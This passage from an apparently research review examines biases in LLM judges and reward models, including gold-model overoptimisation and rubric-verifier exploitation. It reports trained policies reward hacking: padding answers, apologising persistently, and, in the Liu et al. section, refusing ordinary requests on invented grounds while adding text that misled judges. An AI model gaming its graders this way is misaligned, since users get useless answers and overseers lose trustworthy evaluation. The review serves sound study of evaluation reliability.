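The way an answer is presented can also change its score. Lukassen and colleagues tested LLM judges and eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. They tried cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites, invented citations, false claims that most people preferred one answer, and labels that attributed an answer to a famous model. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%.

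Several decision models also favoured an answer when told that most people preferred it or that a famous model wrote it. The prompt had told them to ignore the assistants' names, so telling a grader to ignore a feature is weak protection. Most of the edits mainly changed verdicts the model was already unsure about. Models with well-calibrated probabilities were still biased. The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of grader.

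### A judge's own text and its relatives' text

A judge may give higher marks to answers that it or a model from the same family wrote. One proposed explanation is that the judge favours familiar text. A language model assigns a high probability to text that resembles its own, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that link this probability to biased marks. Another possible explanation is that the judge recognises its own writing.

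Researchers disagree about how much of a judge's preference for its own answers is bias, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting a more trustworthy "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the rates are equal, the judge is probably just bad at hard questions.

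*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly any in two older Claude models, and a bias against its own outputs in Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was about as large as a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias that size could change the order of two closely matched models, but not hide a large difference.

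Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of a judge's self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's own answers with others that were equally predictable to it. Among the most predictable answers, self-preference remained on a programming benchmark (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but almost disappeared on HealthBench (1.03). The programming ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own.

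The bias can also pass from a judge to a model trained on its output. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller "student" model, then use the same strong model, or a related one, to grade the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges clearly favoured their own students. The effect was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was hard to detect when the questions were subjective. Even when no judge grades its own answers, a student's test scores may rise partly because it has picked up the judge's habits.

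### Severity and halo

Two judges can rank answers equally well and still give very different marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average severity differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. On English essays, the judges' severity spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. This exaggerates the gap, because 11 judges will usually span a wider range than two people. After adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still found 8 to 15 times as much variation among the judges as between the people.

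If a rubric lists the qualities of a good essay but doesn't say how good an essay must be to earn full marks, each judge applies its own standard. A constant difference in severity is harmless if one judge marks all the answers, but it matters when a developer uses a fixed pass mark or mixes scores from several judges. Switching to a different version of a judge can also change how severely it marks.

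*Halo* occurs when a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. For example, a grader might give a well-written essay extra credit for its argument. Auditors look for sub-scores that rise and fall together more than the real qualities do. In training, halo could let a policy raise its scores on several criteria by improving only the most noticeable one.

Sunkavalli's evidence on whether the judges show more halo than trained people is mixed. The comparison he planned before collecting data suggested that the judges showed at least as much, but it used different essay tests for judges and people. When he compared them on the same tests, he found no credible evidence of more halo in the judges. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the judges' halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also grades one criterion per call in its main runs.

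### Artifacts in trained reward models

A trained reward model usually scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers can't affect its scores. It can still be sensitive to length and style.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on school mathematics problems. The researchers had a language model expand solutions to at least two to three times their length without changing the answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after a correction that removes the model's length signal.

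| Reward model | Correct solution short: before | After | Correct solution long: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was long, but the other four did worse, so an auditor who looked only for a preference for long answers would have missed their error. The correction worked well for three of these four, with almost no loss on short solutions. It reduced DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions to roughly chance, which suggests that DeBERTa had been relying on length and had little ability to recognise correct mathematics.

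Style also misleads graders. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models perform close to random guessing on the hard items of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. Their success on ordinary pairs may therefore depend partly on formatting and other surface features that happen to accompany better answers.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A reward-model benchmark is also a set of fixed texts. It measures how often a reward model scores the best answer highest. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the first RewardBench as nearly saturated and as favouring reward models trained on GPT-4-generated preferences.

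RewardBench 2 is harder. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as having 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, each case has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The good answers in RewardBench 2 can still differ from the bad ones in superficial ways. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for such features. In the safety category, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly identified the preferred answer. In other categories, length, lists and formatting markers also helped identify it, though the search found no such features in precise instruction following. The program didn't examine any reward models, so its results don't show whether reward models use these features as shortcuts.

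Developers usually want to know whether a high benchmark score predicts a good trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, gives results for nine strong reward models, each used for both best-of-n and training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but PPO results only from 59.5 to 60.7. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results is 0.71, falling to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring reward model. The correlation with PPO results is −0.26, but those results are so close together that noise could determine their order, so this isn't evidence that better reward models produce worse policies. The benchmark still could not pick out the best of these nine models for training.

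Other experiments found larger differences between policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two LLM graders with similar benchmark results, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The larger one also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition test. The paper finds that RewardBench scores correlate with reward model quality overall, but that susceptibility to reward hacking matters more for the result of training.

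An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), even found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models. Accuracy predicts training results weakly partly because it counts all ranking errors equally, although some do far more damage in training than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

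*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Independent researchers would need to check this on other policies. For now, a benchmark can help a developer reject a poor reward model, but a high score is weak evidence that training against that model will go well.

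### Where judges do well, and what helps

Human raters disagree with one another, so a judge should be expected to match people only about as well as people match each other. The frontier models on Mahmoud's panel met this standard. However, Sunkavalli found that the judges were less accurate than a second trained person on three of four English essay sets.

Judges are often much better at comparing systems than at grading single answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two graders that work in different ways ranked 15 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97), but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.56. The agreement on rankings is reassuring for leaderboards, which average over many answers, but reinforcement learning uses the individual scores. The high rank correlation also doesn't rule out artifacts that both graders share.

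*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small judges given an exam's rubric and official answers gave the same scores as the most expensive judges. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the researchers found no bias by answer length or model family. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less. Most of the benefit came from the official answer, which lets a judge compare two texts instead of solving the problem. These results strongly support using LLM judges, but only where an official answer exists.

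The standard correction for order bias is to ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Asking twice doubles the number of calls and leaves some pairs undecided, but those are the pairs on which a single verdict is least reliable.

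An evaluator can correct for length by statistically estimating and removing its effect on the verdicts, or by comparing only answers of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes both methods and notes that the first brought automatic rankings closer to those from human votes. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the reward models above, removing the length signal raised accuracy on long correct solutions by 19 points.

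A developer can correct a judge's severity more easily with human marks for some of the texts. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. At one pass mark, this calibration reduced the worst rate of wrongful fails from 56% to 10%. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge made them more stable but no more accurate.

### Ordinary answers and optimised answers

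Even a careful audit tests only the features its designers thought of, on the answers they collected. The accuracy it reports depends on how often those answers contain features that mislead the grader, and optimising a model against the grader changes how often such features appear in the model's answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the mix of cases in the test set. The judges in the study compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. In the original test set, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50% by removing other cases, the same judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Training a policy against such a judge could also raise the share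 of cases where the more informative answer is wrong.

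## Experiments in which one model stands in for the truth

To find out when optimisation starts to damage true quality, researchers need to know the quality of every answer a policy gives during training. Human ratings are too slow and expensive for this, so many experiments use a strong "gold" model and define its scores as the truth. They have four steps:

1. The gold model scores or compares a large set of answers.
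2. A weaker grader learns from those labels, as an ordinary reward model learns from human preferences.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against the weaker grader.
4. The gold model scores the policy's answers at many points along the way. These scores play no part in the training.

Researchers can plot the weaker grader's proxy score and the gold model's reference score for the same answers. The gold model is usually much larger than the grader. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

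### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as the better one. They then trained graders with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. In the main runs, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning using PPO.

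With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Two formulas fitted the averages well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Scores are scaled so that the starting model averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. Both α and β depend on the grader. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers expect it to be inaccurate when d is very close to 0.

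"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that its best-of-n formula, chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, accurately predicted new results up to n = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

### Reading a curve

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for some grader. (These values are invented to show how the formula works.) The best-of-n curve then looks like this:

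| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, where it reaches α²/(4β), or 1. Sixteen draws give 90% of the largest possible gain. After the peak, the gold score falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and it would take about 24 million draws to return to 0.

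A worse grader might have β = 0.4 and the same α. The score would then peak at 0.63, at about n = 12, and fall to 0.07 by n = 1,000. A developer who used 1,000 draws with each grader would get a large improvement from the better one and almost none from the worse one, although the proxy score would have risen in both cases.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

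Gao and colleagues also use the curves to separate two kinds of error. If quality and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. That share is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, so it is one half when the two variances are equal. Such errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would never make it fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the grader's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but the policy may learn to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

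### Grader size, data and the KL penalty

Larger graders were more resistant to overoptimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every size of grader, while β fell smoothly as the grader grew, so the peak came later and was higher. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, graders of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with grader size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

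The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, was not more prone to overoptimisation than the smaller one. It gained less from optimisation because its gold score started higher, but that score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

The KL penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training earlier would have given the same result. The researchers warn that other training settings might change this. They also found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL divergence that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

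The rise and fall also appears in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

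### Judges that reason before they score

The graders in the 2022 experiment returned a number without writing any reasoning. Many newer LLM judges reason at length first, which makes them more accurate on fixed test sets. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning also makes them safer to train against.

Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored each answer from 0 to 9 in whole numbers. It is a capable grader, as the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues showed. Its scores provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

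The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning. Their reward was 1 minus 1/81 of the squared difference between their score and the gold judge's. A judge that gave a 5 where the gold judge gave a 7 would get 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95.

The team used these judges to train the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on a pool of about 117,000 prompts, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts. With a reasoning judge, the team used as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours.

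All the policies trained on non-reasoning judges ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge gave a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

By contrast, the gold scores of policies trained on the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and had not fallen by the end of training.

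The researchers had also measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On the scale used here, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of training policies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
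| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict the results of training policies on it. The 14B judge that used rubrics written by the gold judge for each prompt had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still learned to exploit it. The distilled 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less often, yet policies trained on it got high gold scores.

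Reasoning alone did not prevent reward hacking. Without distillation, the reasoning judges did no better than the non-reasoning ones. The 1.7B reasoning judge still led to a decline, though a milder one than its non-reasoning counterpart. The 8B judge in the table wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. Versions that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens produced weaker policies on average, and the hacking was worse with the shortest reasoning.

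### High gold scores for useless answers

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy trained on the 4B distilled reasoning judge had learned to mislead judges. In the more than 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text that led the judge to approve the refusal. These answers would have given a user nothing useful, but the gold judge gave them high marks, so the gold scores alone would make the distilled reasoning judges look like a solution to reward hacking.

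The gold judge's instructions already included rules against manipulative answers, because the researchers had seen such answers in a preliminary study. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained on an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, nearly matched o3 in both categories. It scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This policy also used misleading text, including invented requirements that GPT-4.1 tended to treat as part of the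 user's request.

A small model that appears to match o3 in this way is strong evidence that a benchmark score can be badly wrong. But the severity of the problem may vary. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, and judges newer than GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, may be harder to mislead.

Distillation may explain why the gold scores kept rising. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also learns some of its mistakes. A policy that exploits these shared mistakes raises both its proxy score and its gold score, whereas exploiting a mistake that only the small judge makes raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that reasoning judges trained without distillation led to the usual decline in the gold score.

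### Averaging several reward models

One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, on the assumption that they will make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score a good answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a padded answer 4.0, 0.5 and 0.6. The first model alone would rank the padded answer higher, but the good answer has the higher average, 2.0 to 1.7. If the second model also overrated padding and gave the padded answer 3.9, that answer's average would rise to 2.8, above the good answer's. A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score, which would still favour the good answer, 1.9 to 0.6. No way of combining the scores helps if all three models overrate padding.

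*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests cautious combinations of reward models in the gold-model design and finds that they reduce overoptimisation. The benefit remained when the researchers added errors to 25% of the labels. They did this to imitate human annotators, who typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute than running several large reward models, because three small scoring layers share one language model. The experiment used a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion, both from the OPT family. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The shared version and three separate reward models both did better, and reached similar gold scores.

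These results show that an ensemble can correct mistakes its members do not share. But reward models trained on the same preference data can easily learn the same artifacts, such as a bias towards long answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Updating the reward model during training

To keep a reward model accurate as the policy's answers change, developers can collect fresh human labels on the latest answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a training run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

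d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round gives a score of 1.36 at d = 2.72, and two rounds give 2.30. The formula cannot hold for every k, because the score would then grow without limit as the same run was divided into more rounds. It also assumes that each new reward model is trained on new labels.

Collecting those labels is slow, and retraining a large reward model at every step takes a lot of computation. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, a method that needs no new labels. An ordinary reward model takes only the text of an answer as input. R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing that text. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring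 one. An extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores. Only the scoring layer and a small module that processes the hidden states change, so the update adds little computation.

The motivating example is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this by apologising persistently, and training collapsed. The paper gives no measurements for this illustration, but it reports evidence that hidden states can reveal reward hacking. The researchers sorted answers by hand into hacked and normal groups and compared their hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 within the hacked group, 0.75 within the normal group and 0.45 between the two.

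The main experiments measure how often an LLM judge prefers the policy's answers. They include AlpacaEval 2, a chat test scored with a correction for length, and a test on summaries of forum posts. The results below are for RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, chat | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
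|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated scoring layer, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M gave the best result on both tasks. The hidden states mattered, because replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%, below that of the fixed reward model. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states improved the chat result but made the summary result much worse, so frequent updates alone are not safe.

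R2M's weak point is that it builds its new training pairs from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates apologies, the answer with the most apologies may get the highest score, and the update will train the reward model to prefer it even more strongly. The hidden states might help the reward model tell such answers apart, but the labels don't mark the apologetic answer as worse.

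Huang and colleagues found that the updated reward model was more accurate than the original on a test set of preference pairs. With the Llama policy, its accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the original. That is good evidence of improvement on ordinary answers. But their experiments had no gold model to track the quality of the policy's own answers during training. They show that R2M produced better policies, as judged by LLMs, but not that it prevented overoptimisation. R2M's higher reward scores during training add little evidence, because the reward model that produced them was changing too.

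### When the gold model is wrong

A gold model is also a grader and has its own artifacts. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", to which the expected answer is a sponge.

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
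| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly gave the tornado a lower score. But it scored the pothole above the sponge, so by its scores quality had recovered and reached a new high at n = 30,000. One riddle has little effect on an average over many questions, but an error that appears in many answers would distort the whole curve.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design measured how far the grader departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once policies could. By 2026, Liu and colleagues had trained an 8-billion-parameter policy whose answers systematically misled a much larger gold judge.

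A falling gold score is therefore more informative than a rising one. When the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, the policy has probably exploited an error that the gold model does not share. When both rise, the answers may have improved, or the policy may have found an error that both graders make. Using reference judges from several developers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, makes a shared error less likely. The Arena-Hard result was a weak check for shared errors because OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people discovered the problem by reading the answers.

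## Training runs against rubric graders and answer checkers

In gold-model experiments, researchers build the graders themselves, but developers usually train on ready-made ones, such as a commercial language model that checks rubric criteria or compares a response with the correct answer. Several teams have tracked training runs that used such graders and checked the results with stronger judges, known answers or, in robotics, a simulator.

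### A weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four separate runs. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts, and two used 19,806 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B graded the other, with all other settings unchanged. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges and had no influence on the training.

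To separate real improvement from exploited verifier mistakes, the team looked at newly credited criteria. The policy answered the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps, and a criterion counted as newly credited if the training verifier credited it at that check but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, measured by rubric weight, that all three reference judges reject.

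An invented rubric with five criteria shows the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Training verifier, previous check | Training verifier, now | Reference judges that credit it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | credits | credits | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 4 | rejects | credits | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 | rejects | credits | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 | rejects | credits | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 2 | rejects | rejects | 0 of 3 |

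Criteria 2, 3 and 4 are newly credited, and their weights add up to 10. Criterion 2, which has a weight of 4, is the only one of these that all three reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. If rejection by a majority of the judges were enough, criterion 4 would also count and the rate would be 70%. The researchers therefore regard their published rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable unless the three judges are all too strict in the same way.

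With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. By the end of the medical run graded by GPT-4o-mini, nearly two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that none of the reference judges found in the answers.

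An audit would have underestimated this difference between the verifiers. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, or two to four times as many as GPT-OSS-120B. During training it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits. (The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because the audit followed the majority of the reference judges and the training measure requires all three to agree.)

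The policies trained on the weak verifier improved at first. In medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. A developer who watched only the training score would have trained for another 200 steps with no benefit. The paper also proposes a warning signal that is calculated from the policy's own probabilities and needs no reference judges.

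As an outside check, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain according to the published scores, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

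Using a larger policy did not avoid the problem. The team repeated the weak medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger policies got higher scores from the reference judges.

The reliability of these rates depends on the reference judges. The team compared all the graders with about 6,400 pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The reference judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did, some of the credits the judges rejected in its runs may have been correct. The contrast between the two training verifiers is better supported,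 because GPT-4o-mini also agreed less with the experts.

### Three kinds of verifier mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each, GPT-5.4 compared the explanations from the training verifier and the reference judges, then wrote one sentence on why the verifier had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented but follow the paper's descriptions.

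| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the maximum daily dose and the danger of exceeding it. The answer gives only the dose. |
| Treating implied content as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the patient should avoid alcohol. The answer only tells the patient to avoid it. |
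| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the maximum daily dose. The answer tells the patient to follow the label. |

The most common mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The grading prompt had told the verifier to give credit only if the answer met every part. This instruction did not prevent the error, as with the judges that ignored instructions about assistants' names.

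The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both verifiers. The policies exploited the same kinds of mistakes more often instead of finding new kinds. Mahmoud's team concludes that these mistakes reflect fundamental limits of rubric verification rather than the weaknesses of one model. That conclusion may be too strong, since both verifiers came from the same developer, and especially since language models also sorted the mistakes into types. Developers could still use the result, for example by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

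### An incomplete rubric, correctly applied

Even a verifier that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong medical run with the starting model on 500 prompts. The three frontier judges preferred the final policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

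The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is how the rubrics distribute their weight. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, and checks of factual correctness made up 3.6%. Under a rubric with these weights, a new paragraph that meets criteria worth 5% of the total raises the score even if it contains a false claim that loses the full 3.6% for factual correctness.

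The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Its answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims, though a long answer with four false statements is still worse for a patient than a short one with two.

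The judges working without the rubric were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which probably widened the gap. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors per answer, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower mark. Different instructions might have weakened the preference for the starting model, but they would not have removed the extra false claims.

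A better verifier reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the judges had no rubric.

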